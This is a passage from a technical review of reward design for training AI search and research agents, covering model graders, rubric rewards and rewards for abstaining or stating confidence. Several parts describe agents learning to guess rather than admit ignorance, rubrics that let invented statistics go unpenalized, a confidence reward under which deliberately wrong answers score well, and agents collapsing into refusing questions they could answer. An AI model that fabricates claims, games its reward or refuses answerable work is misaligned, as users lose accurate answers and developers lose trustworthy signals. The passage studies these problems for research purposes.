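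Flash and Flash-Lite belong to the same family and agreed on 97.62% of verdicts, so this test is only partly independent. If one wrongly accepts an answer, the other may well accept it too. In a smaller but more reassuring experiment in the same work, Wan and colleagues replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5-Nano, a cheap OpenAI model, and found no clear difference in performance. An agent trained with an OpenAI grader had no particular reason to learn to exploit a Google model's errors, yet it seems to have done just as well.

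They also tried adding a small reward for giving any answer, even a wrong one. This made almost no difference, although Xu and colleagues had blamed answer avoidance on wrong and missing answers both earning 0, as they do without the added reward.

Neither comparison tests a grader against the best string reward. Wu and colleagues tested only against exact match, and Wan and colleagues only against plain F1, which Xu and colleagues improved with penalties. Exact match may do worse because it is too strict, since in *R1-Searcher* it trained a weaker agent than a looser rule called cover exact match. The evidence so far supports the claim that strict string matching fails to reward some correct answers, but it is less clear how much of this loss a well-designed string reward could recover.

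The choice of reward is only one influence on the result. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use lacks the supporting documents for 3,321 of the study's 9,000 training questions. Adding the missing documents before training raised exact-match scores by 2 to 6 points, about as much as the gain from GPT-4o's verdicts in MMSearch-R1. Without those documents, an agent trained with Search-R1's method still answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, apparently often from memory. A grader given only the final answer and the reference would reward those answers, as exact match does.

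### The cost of a verdict and current practice

At each training step, Wan and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 64 questions, so a run of 320 steps can produce 163,840 answers to grade. In the main MMSearch-R1 run, a single step produced 4,096. Using a small grader reduces the cost. Flash-Lite costs a fifth as much as Flash, and GPT-5-Nano costs half as much as Flash-Lite for input text. Wan and colleagues' agent also uses Flash-Lite to read web pages, up to 20,000 tokens at a time, and grading a short answer costs little by comparison.

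Time can be a bigger concern than money. Zhao, Li and colleagues matched names by string in their agent's reasoning partly to avoid holding up training while a language model read each long trace. Grading a final answer takes much less reading, and how much the delay matters depends on how slow the rest of the rollout is. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that their agents waited an average of 186 seconds per rollout for results from the live web, and 0.8 seconds when they searched a local collection of pages instead. A grading call of one or two seconds would add little to the wait for live web results, but it would take longer than all the searching in the local collection.

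Model graders have become a common choice for agents that learn from the live web. The agent of Wan and colleagues is one example. Another is WebExplorer, also from 2025, which learned from DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. But academic comparisons often keep string matching. In 2026, Zhao, Ding and colleagues used exact match for both training and testing, and all four methods they compared started from that reward.

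Some developers use exact match to score the final answer and a model grader for judgments that have no reference string. In *RE-Searcher* (2025), Fu, Mei and colleagues trained an agent to state a goal before each search and then assess whether the results met it. GPT-4o-mini checked each assessment, and correct ones added to the reward. The agent's assessments were close to random without this added reward. Including it raised exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 0.414 to 0.476, but the gain on HotpotQA was only about one point.

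*O²-Searcher* (2025) compares meaning without asking a model for a verdict. For open-ended questions, the reference is a set of key findings. A language model converts each finding into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A program pairs the agent's findings with the reference findings by similarity and computes an F1 score over the pairs. The score is graded, and there is no verdict to parse. However, similarity is a less precise test than equivalence, because two findings that differ only in a date or a "not" can have very similar embeddings.

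DR Tulu 2 used reinforcement learning alone to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on questions written by an agent. The question-writing agent explores a collection of documents, then uses what it finds to write both a question and its verifier, the means of checking an answer. Chen, Faria and colleagues built training sets this way for general web search, company filings and the synthesis of scientific literature. The trained agent averaged 49.3% on ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the strongest earlier open research agent. Questions about company filings can have a short reference answer, but a single reference answer can't represent every acceptable synthesis of scientific literature.

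## The case for grading long answers against a rubric

Two good reports on the same question may cite different studies, stress different findings and share hardly any sentences. A grader that compares each report with a stored one therefore has to judge which differences matter. Supporters of rubrics want those judgments made in advance, in a list of what a good answer to the question should contain and which faults it should avoid. The grader then only has to check each item.

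In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published about 40,000 of these lists for medical and scientific questions. One question gives a patient's weight and blood test results and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two with the highest weight, 5 each, require the answer to apply a standard formula and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4, and showing the arithmetic has a weight of 3. A small model might not know whether 150 milliequivalents is a safe dose, but it can easily check whether an answer recommends it.

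Separate criteria are also easier to inspect than a single score, because a checklist shows a developer which items an answer failed. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that developers can control what a model learns by choosing the criteria. According to their survey, the technical reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 suggest that commercial developers already train with rubric-like criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting quality into criteria extends reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

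*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that model graders grade research reports more accurately than traditional reward models do, but that they use imprecise criteria and have limited knowledge. A rubric can supply precise criteria and some of the missing facts.

### From checklist to reward

A criterion's weight is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues use, an answer earns the points for a fault by avoiding it:

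reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / sum of the sizes of all weights

For example, a rubric for a report on a new drug might give +5 for naming its main side effect, +3 for comparing it with an older drug and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. A report that names the side effect, leaves out the comparison and doesn't recommend an unsafe dose scores (5 + 4)/(5 + 3 + 4) = 0.75.

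If the agent adds an invented statistic, such as that the drug helps 83% of patients, the score is still 0.75, because no criterion mentions it. Under GRPO, the reports with and without the invention get the same advantage, so training doesn't discourage it. The developer could add a criterion against unsupported claims, but the grader would then have to check every statement in the report, which is no longer a small task.

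*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula. It subtracts points for each fault and divides by the positive weights only, so the same report scores 5/8 = 0.625, and a very bad report can score below zero. This difference has no effect on training under GRPO. Both formulas take the points for good content minus the points for faults, then shift and rescale that number by amounts that are the same for every rollout of the question. GRPO cancels the shift by subtracting the group's mean and the rescaling by dividing by the standard deviation. The choice of formula matters only if the developer adds other rewards to the rubric score or uses a training method without this normalization.

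### Rubrics from experts and from reference answers

Experts are the most obvious people to write a rubric. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Gunjal and colleagues put the total at about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI also released a smaller set that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, contains only highly validated criteria.

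Few developers can hire hundreds of physicians, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write their 40,000 rubrics from reference answers. To test whether rubrics improve training, they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model answered from memory, without a search engine. In every run, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10, and only the material given to this grader varied between runs.

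| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model that had not seen the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model that had seen the reference answer | 35.9% |

Turning the reference answer into a rubric raised the score by 4.2 points more than showing it to the grader directly. Even without a reference answer, a rubric added 8.1 points. The stronger model's medical knowledge probably explains little of that gain, because a similar run with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 31.9%.

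HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, are more reassuring. Rubric training raised accuracy there by up to 7% relative to training on plain ratings, even though the model was trained only on open-ended questions.

The results give less support to using many small checks. Gunjal and colleagues had the grader check each criterion separately and added up the weights, as in the formula above. This did worse overall than having the grader read the whole rubric and give a single rating. They describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. In another test, removing the labels that mark some criteria as more important than others raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the criteria about faults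 left it at 37.2%.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which faults will occur. Their published examples also point to a simpler problem, which is that faults are worded inconsistently. The bicarbonate rubric describes the fault as an answer that "does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast, while a chemistry rubric says the answer "must not" make a certain assumption. Meeting the first description is bad and meeting the second is good, so a grader that applies both literally will score one of them backwards, whether the weight is positive or negative. A grader giving one overall rating can more easily infer what the rubric's author meant.

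The chemistry rubric has another flaw. Its question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer states that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so o3-mini must have supplied most of them itself. One criterion, with a weight of 4, requires an explanation of what immulcifiers do, so an answer that pointed out that they don't exist could lose those points.

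### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can't anticipate everything the policy will do. It also becomes less useful as the policy improves, because GRPO learns nothing from a criterion that every rollout meets. Shao and colleagues therefore keep rewriting the rubric while they train DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent that writes reports with citations and is the predecessor of DR Tulu 2. The procedure has four steps:

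1. Before training, a program searches the web for the question, and GPT-4.1 writes a first set of criteria from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the policy writes several reports on the question. GPT-4.1 reads them, along with what the agent retrieved and the current rubric, and proposes up to five new criteria. Some reward strengths that the rubric has missed. Others penalize faults, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look more precise.
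3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports got the same score. It ranks the others by how much their scores varied and keeps only the top ones.

The last step avoids grading on criteria that GRPO can't learn from, but it can also delete criteria that could become useful later. If every report in a group contains invented statistics, a new criterion against them gives all the reports the same score, and the program deletes it. GPT-4.1 would have to propose it again once some reports no longer contained invented statistics.

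Shao and colleagues show the benefit of adding criteria in an experiment on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (answering with the help of retrieved documents). The rubric began with one criterion, that the survey mention the first paper on the method. Some of the policy's answers contained irrelevant Python code, which this criterion did not prohibit. After GPT-4.1 added criteria against the code, such answers became less common than in a run with the original criterion alone.

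Searching also makes criteria more specific. When a model wrote rubrics from memory, only 22% of the criteria stated a particular fact, compared with 56% of those based on an initial search and 52% of those added during training. Specificity matters because an agent can satisfy a vague criterion, such as "discuss benchmarks", with made-up facts.

Shao and colleagues compared kinds of fixed rubric by training an early version of the agent on scientific questions for 500 steps. SQAv2 in the table is a test of summarising scientific literature.

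| Training reward | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Rubrics written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Rubrics written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

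Nearly all the improvement is on SQAv2, the test most like the training questions. The main run, which used more varied questions and lasted much longer, improved all four scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points. The average rose from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. DR Tulu also beat the best earlier open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, by 15.6 points, but part of that lead comes from SQAv2, where answers earn credit for citations, which Tongyi's agent doesn't write.

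Rewriting the rubric accounts for a small part of the improvement. In a direct comparison, it added up to 2 points over fixed rubrics written after a search, though the gap was still growing as training continued. The method doesn't seem to need a grader stronger than the policy. After 1,000 steps, the gain was 5.7 points when the GPT models wrote and applied the rubrics, and 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both.

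Rewritten rubrics showed no clear advantage over good fixed ones in a later comparison. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DR Tulu against their own agent, which also started from Qwen3-8B but trained with GRPO on fixed rubrics. On the three benchmarks that neither agent had trained on, DR Tulu averaged 53.9 and the agent with fixed rubrics 55.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because the two agents had different training data and DR Tulu ran without its usual tool for searching papers.

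Other developers now train both the policy and the model that writes the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both at every step, partly because a rubric can be so strict early in training that every answer gets a low score. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between training the two, so that the rubric writer always learns from the current policy's answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer on cases where the existing criteria no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift.

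### Criteria for the search

A rubric for the report includes little about how the agent should search, so an efficient search and one full of detours can earn the same reward. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for the search itself. Their questions had short answers, so they could keep F1 as the reward for the answer and add a score for the search.

To find the criteria, a model called Qwen3-Plus compares the rollout with the highest F1 with the runner-up and with the worst one, and drafts descriptions of what the better search did differently. A program keeps a draft only if its scores vary within the group and tend to rise with F1. Once enough drafts have accumulated, Qwen3-Plus combines them into general criteria that can apply to any question, such as stopping only when the evidence is sufficient. ARBOR applies two of these criteria at a time. Qwen3-Plus compares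 pairs of rollouts under each criterion, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

reward = F1 + 0.1 × (rollout's average search score − group's average search score)

Suppose four rollouts all give wrong answers with an F1 of 0, and their search scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Without ARBOR, every advantage would be zero. ARBOR makes the rewards 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the best search gets an advantage of +1.41 and the worst gets −1.41. This example leaves out ARBOR's shrinking of negative search scores. As with the small penalty for giving no answer, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when the answers tie, the search score's weight of 0.1 doesn't reduce its effect on the advantages.

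Liu and colleagues compared ARBOR with GRPO rewarded on F1 alone and with DAPO, which discards tied groups. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, with Qwen3-Plus as the grader.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 56.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.8 | 59.1 | 62.8 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7% to 23.4%. Qwen3-Plus wrote the criteria, applied them and graded the tests, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. But grading with DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same trend, and exact-match scores were also 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than with GRPO.

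Compared with GRPO, separate checklists for each question, in the style of Gunjal and colleagues, raised accuracy by 1.3 points for the smallest model, made no difference for the middle one and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the largest. Short answers already have a usable reward, so a checklist may add little.

For long reports, Zhu and colleagues use the report's rubric to reward individual research steps. Whenever the agent opens a page, a grader checks how much support the page adds for each criterion beyond what earlier pages provided, and awards 0, 0.2 or 0.5. A search earns credit if it led to useful pages or returned useful snippets. This method averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for GRPO with the same data and final reward. When the grader ignored earlier pages, the average on three of these benchmarks was 3.0 points lower, probably because the agent could earn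 credit for finding the same evidence again. Despite the extra grading, 200 training steps took 14.9% less time than with GRPO, in part because the agent learned to research more efficiently.

### Spreading one verdict over the words

Within an answer, GRPO still rewards padding as strongly as the sentence that met a criterion. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the grader's internal calculations to distinguish the two. The grader, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, reads the answer and one criterion, then outputs "True" or "False". If the verdict is "True", the method calculates how much each token contributed to it.

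Inside the model, each token has its own embedding. The program calculates the gradient, which measures how the log-probability of the verdict would change if the numbers in the embedding changed slightly. It then multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the results:

contribution of a token = gradient · embedding

share of a token = exp(contribution / τ) / sum of exp(contribution / τ) over all tokens

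reward of a token = share × reward for the criterion

The setting τ controls how strongly the reward concentrates on a few tokens, and the shares always add up to 1. Each token's credit is its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, since early words influence what follows. For a criterion worth 1 and a four-token answer with shares of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the credits are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. As a side effect, credit for positive criteria can only fall as the answer goes on. The baseline is the average over all tokens in the group, so the last words of even an excellent answer tend to get a negative advantage.

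Grad2Reward still improved on plain GRPO with the same kind of rubric reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of medical and scientific questions, and Grad2Reward scored higher than GRPO in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. On HealthBench, the smallest model reached 44.5, compared with 39.5 under GRPO. Grad2Reward also scored higher than GRPO in every comparison under a second test grader from another developer. RuscaRL, a method that uses the rubric to guide the policy's attempts, scored higher than Grad2Reward in two of the twelve comparisons under the first grader. None of these models used a search engine, so the results don't show how well Grad2Reward works for search agents.

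Grad2Reward can only divide up the reward from verdicts the grader has already given. In the drug report, the invented statistic might get a smaller share of the reward than the sentence on side effects, but the grader would still not have judged the statistic false.

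## The case for rewarding an admission of not knowing

Reference answers and rubrics help a grader recognise a good answer, but some questions are too hard for the agent, or have no answer in the documents it can search. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0 on those questions, the agent learns to guess, even with a perfect grader. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers. It proves that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

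Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. A search engine helps if it finds the answer, but if it doesn't, under such grading a guess still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Under GRPO, this incentive trains the agent to guess. Suppose an agent attempts a hard question eight times, guessing wrongly six times, guessing correctly once and abstaining once. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the abstention and each wrong guess get −0.38. The advantages of the seven guesses sum to +0.38, so the update favours guessing over abstaining.

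### The price of a wrong answer

The usual remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c, then an answer with probability p of being right has this expected reward:

expected reward = p − (1 − p) × c

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this is positive, which rearranges to:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected reward for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
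|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |

An agent that is 60% sure should therefore answer under the first two penalties and abstain under the third. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence t in the question itself, along with the matching penalty of t/(1 − t), so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. (They pair a confidence of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

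Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. Adding c to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + c gives 1 for a right answer, c/(1 + c) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 is therefore equivalent to half a point for abstaining, and GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

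### Refusals that training removes

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how ordinary rewards affect refusals in mathematics. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting the condition that a list of consecutive numbers starts at 1. A model with ordinary training assumed that this list had 18 numbers and answered anyway. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards.

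When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the figure rose to 85%. Accuracy on five sets of answerable problems fell by 0 to 7 points. Refusals of unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99%, although the training contained only mathematics. However, the factual test had no answerable questions, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%.

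Search agents also admit ignorance less often after training. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the *ReSearch* agent trained from it. Both were told to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. Training raised the share of right answers from 41.25% to 51.25% and cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 18.75% to 3.65%. The share of wrong answers therefore rose from 40% to about 45%, a difference of about four answers on a test of only 80 questions.

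*EchoSpec* (2026) reports a larger effect on questions whose supporting evidence is missing. Training Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's exact-match reward cut the abstention rate on these questions from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. Every model in the study abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the main evidence was missing than when it was available.

### One reward for every abstention

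*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the rule with a penalty of 1, so a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The models are given up to 50 retrieved web pages with each question and don't run searches themselves. A language model compares each answer with the reference. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, the benchmark that also supplied the training questions.

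| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Averaged over four benchmarks, the drop in accuracy was larger, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

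In the earlier group with one right guess, six wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is now −0.625. The abstention gets an advantage of +0.90 and each wrong guess gets −0.54. Wei and colleagues state that a group discourages abstaining if it contains a right answer, but in this example one right answer is not enough. An abstention gets a negative advantage only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the same 50% threshold as before.

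Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, wrong answers were 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%, and right answers were 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5%, in that order. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong answers, which is what a reward of 0 optimizes. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score highest.

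One of their experiments replaced the model grader with rule-based string matching. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but right answers minus wrong answers came to −3.6, so the model got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions. Under this reward, the model loses a point for each right answer that string matching rejects, instead of earning nothing, so abstaining looks safer than it is.

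CRAG is an especially bad fit for string matching. One of its reference answers is a full sentence saying that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year but has had two nominations. The model answered "0", which is correct but shares no words with the reference. The experiment is strong evidence against combining penalties with string matching on data like this, but weaker evidence against it when the answers are short names.

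### A reward that depends on the question

TruthRL rewards an abstention equally on easy and hard questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the reward by how hard each question is for the agent. The researchers used their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia on 5,000 questions. They tested it on HotpotQA and two similar datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. During training, GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, graded the answers, and the agent also earned rewards for good citations.

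A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. To set the reward for abstaining, Zhang and colleagues first estimate p, the share of attempts in which an agent with ordinary training answers the question correctly. They count any p below 0.05 as 0.05. The reward then starts from:

base reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

They call the exponent γ the "courage" factor, although a smaller exponent produces a bolder agent:

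| Estimated chance of success (p) | Base reward, γ = 1 | Base reward, γ = 0.2 | Base reward, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |

Answering earns more reward on average than abstaining when the chance of being right, p, exceeds the reward for abstaining. If the estimates are accurate, the agent should answer questions with p above 50% when γ is 1, and above about 25% when γ is 0.2. When γ is 0, abstaining earns nothing, so a guess is always worthwhile.

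A second mechanism adjusts the reward for abstaining to push the agent's refusal rate toward the rate implied by the estimates, which is 1 minus the average of p^γ. The reward falls if the agent refuses more often than that and rises if it refuses less often. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 40% of the time. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining on a question with p = 30% drops from 0.21 to −0.09, which is worse than a wrong answer. If the agent refuses only 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.61. The program smooths these changes over several training steps.

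For their main results, Zhang and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate 5,000 successful searches by GPT-oss-120b. The table gives averages over the three datasets. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and refusals.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
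| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

With γ at 0.2, precision (the share of the agent's answers that are right) rose from 0.559 to 0.662, while accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Wrong answers fell by 15.7 percentage points, or more than a third, and right answers fell by 2.3 points. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right answer does good, since 2.3/15.7 is about 0.15.

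A fixed reward of 0.2 produced nearly the same share of wrong answers as AWA-RL with γ at 0.2, but its share of right answers was 4.1 points lower. The benefit of adjusting the reward is less clear at stricter settings. With γ at 0.5, AWA-RL's share of right answers was 1.5 points higher than with a fixed reward of 0.4, but its share of wrong answers was also 1.7 points higher. A γ of 0.2 was also the best of six settings on these same tests, so it might do slightly worse on new questions.

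Wei and colleagues tried a cruder adjustment, with less success. They sampled 256 answers to each question before training and gave abstentions a reward of +1 when all 256 were wrong. On CRAG this lowered the score, measured as right answers minus wrong answers, from 37.2 to 32.7, perhaps because the estimates of what the model could answer went out of date as it improved. AWA-RL may have done better because it takes its estimates from an agent that has already had ordinary training, and because its thermostat keeps correcting the reward.

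### Agents that refuse too much

Refusing takes a few words, while answering can take many searches, so an agent rewarded for refusing may stop trying to answer. Xu and colleagues' F1-trained agent stopped answering even though it got no reward for refusing. Zhang and colleagues found that, without a warm start, a fixed abstention reward of only 0.05 led their agent to refuse 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly.

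Under the threshold rule, a reward of 0.05 should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. GRPO's rescaling probably explains why the reward had a much larger effect, as with ARBOR's small search score. If seven rollouts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.05 or 0.5. Hard questions produce many such groups early in training. Once all the rollouts abstain, they earn the same reward and learning stops.

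The same rescaling can undo a chosen penalty, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. When abstaining is common, a group may contain seven abstentions and one answer. That answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 3. Answering therefore breaks even at a 50% chance of being right, even if the developer chose a penalty of 3 to set that threshold at 75%. The threshold is also 50% with the reward of 0.05 once most rollouts abstain, and an untrained agent's chance of success is lower than that on many multi-step questions.

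Che and colleagues also show how refusals can spread from hard questions to easy ones. A model's decisions to answer different questions depend partly on the same parameters. If answering loses points on average, training shifts those parameters towards refusal, even on questions the model would get right. As the model answers less often, it has fewer chances to learn that some answers earn reward. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model should counteract this, but in their analysis its effect weakens at the same rate as the reward's.

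Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions on which answering everything lost points on average. On questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, though it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. This drop did not occur in a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed too, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The set-up is artificial, since the model couldn't search and had to decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse.

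TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest this may be because answering did not lose points on its data. That explanation fits the results with retrieved pages in the CRAG table, where Llama was right more often than wrong before training. It doesn't fit the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retrieved pages. Before training, that model answered 30.6% of questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly. After training, it abstained on about 66% but still answered 24.9% correctly.

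One way to address excessive refusals is to reward an admission only when it seems justified. In BAPO, "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if none of the rollouts in the group found the right answer. Liu and colleagues also leave this reward mostly off until accuracy stops improving, and withhold it from questions on which the rollouts still give many different answers. The table shows their results with a 3-billion-parameter agent.

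| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 0% | 54.9% |
| Always 0.5 | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 38.4% |

BAPO cut wrong answers by 16.5 points and lost almost no right ones. To see whether the refusals made sense, Liu and colleagues gave the refused questions to an agent with ordinary training. The 7-billion-parameter version of that agent failed on 76.7% of them, compared with about 48% of all questions in the main tests. The refusals were far from random, but nearly a quarter were on questions that an agent of the same size could answer.

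Changing the training questions has less predictable results. Zhang and colleagues applied Shi and colleagues' approach to search agents, making 30% of the training questions unanswerable. The agent refused 52.2% of the test questions without a warm start and 1.8% with one. Zhang and colleagues also warn that agents could refuse most often on subjects that models know poorly, such as minority cultures, so some users would get fewer answers than others.

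A refusal can be useful if it helps the user find an answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a 3-billion-parameter model for identifying the missing information as well as for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning and hand the question to a fallback, such as another system. The reward for stopping represents the value of that fallback, so a developer with a good one can let the model abstain more often.

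### Rewarding stated confidence

Another way to avoid a collapse into refusals is to have the agent always answer and state how likely it is to be right. The developer can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence. Wei and colleagues list several rewards of this kind, including one from a method called RLCR, in which "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

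A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.2 loses only 0.04. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 loses 0.27.

The reward must also favor correct answers. SaySelf, an earlier method, uses 1 − 2 × (correct − confidence)². A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1, as much as a right answer with full confidence. An honest 30% guess earns only 0.58 on average, so the agent would score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Che and colleagues prove that when the reward depends only on the squared error of the confidence, this problem affects any question with less than a 50% chance of success. They recommend giving correctness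 more weight than the confidence term.

With correctness weighted twice as heavily, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold for answering rose from 0.47 to about 0.8. A small add-on computed this confidence from the model's internal state after it read the question, not from its written answers. A search agent would need to update its confidence after each search, because a question that looks unanswerable at first may become easy once the agent finds the right page.

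## The case for checking claims against their sources

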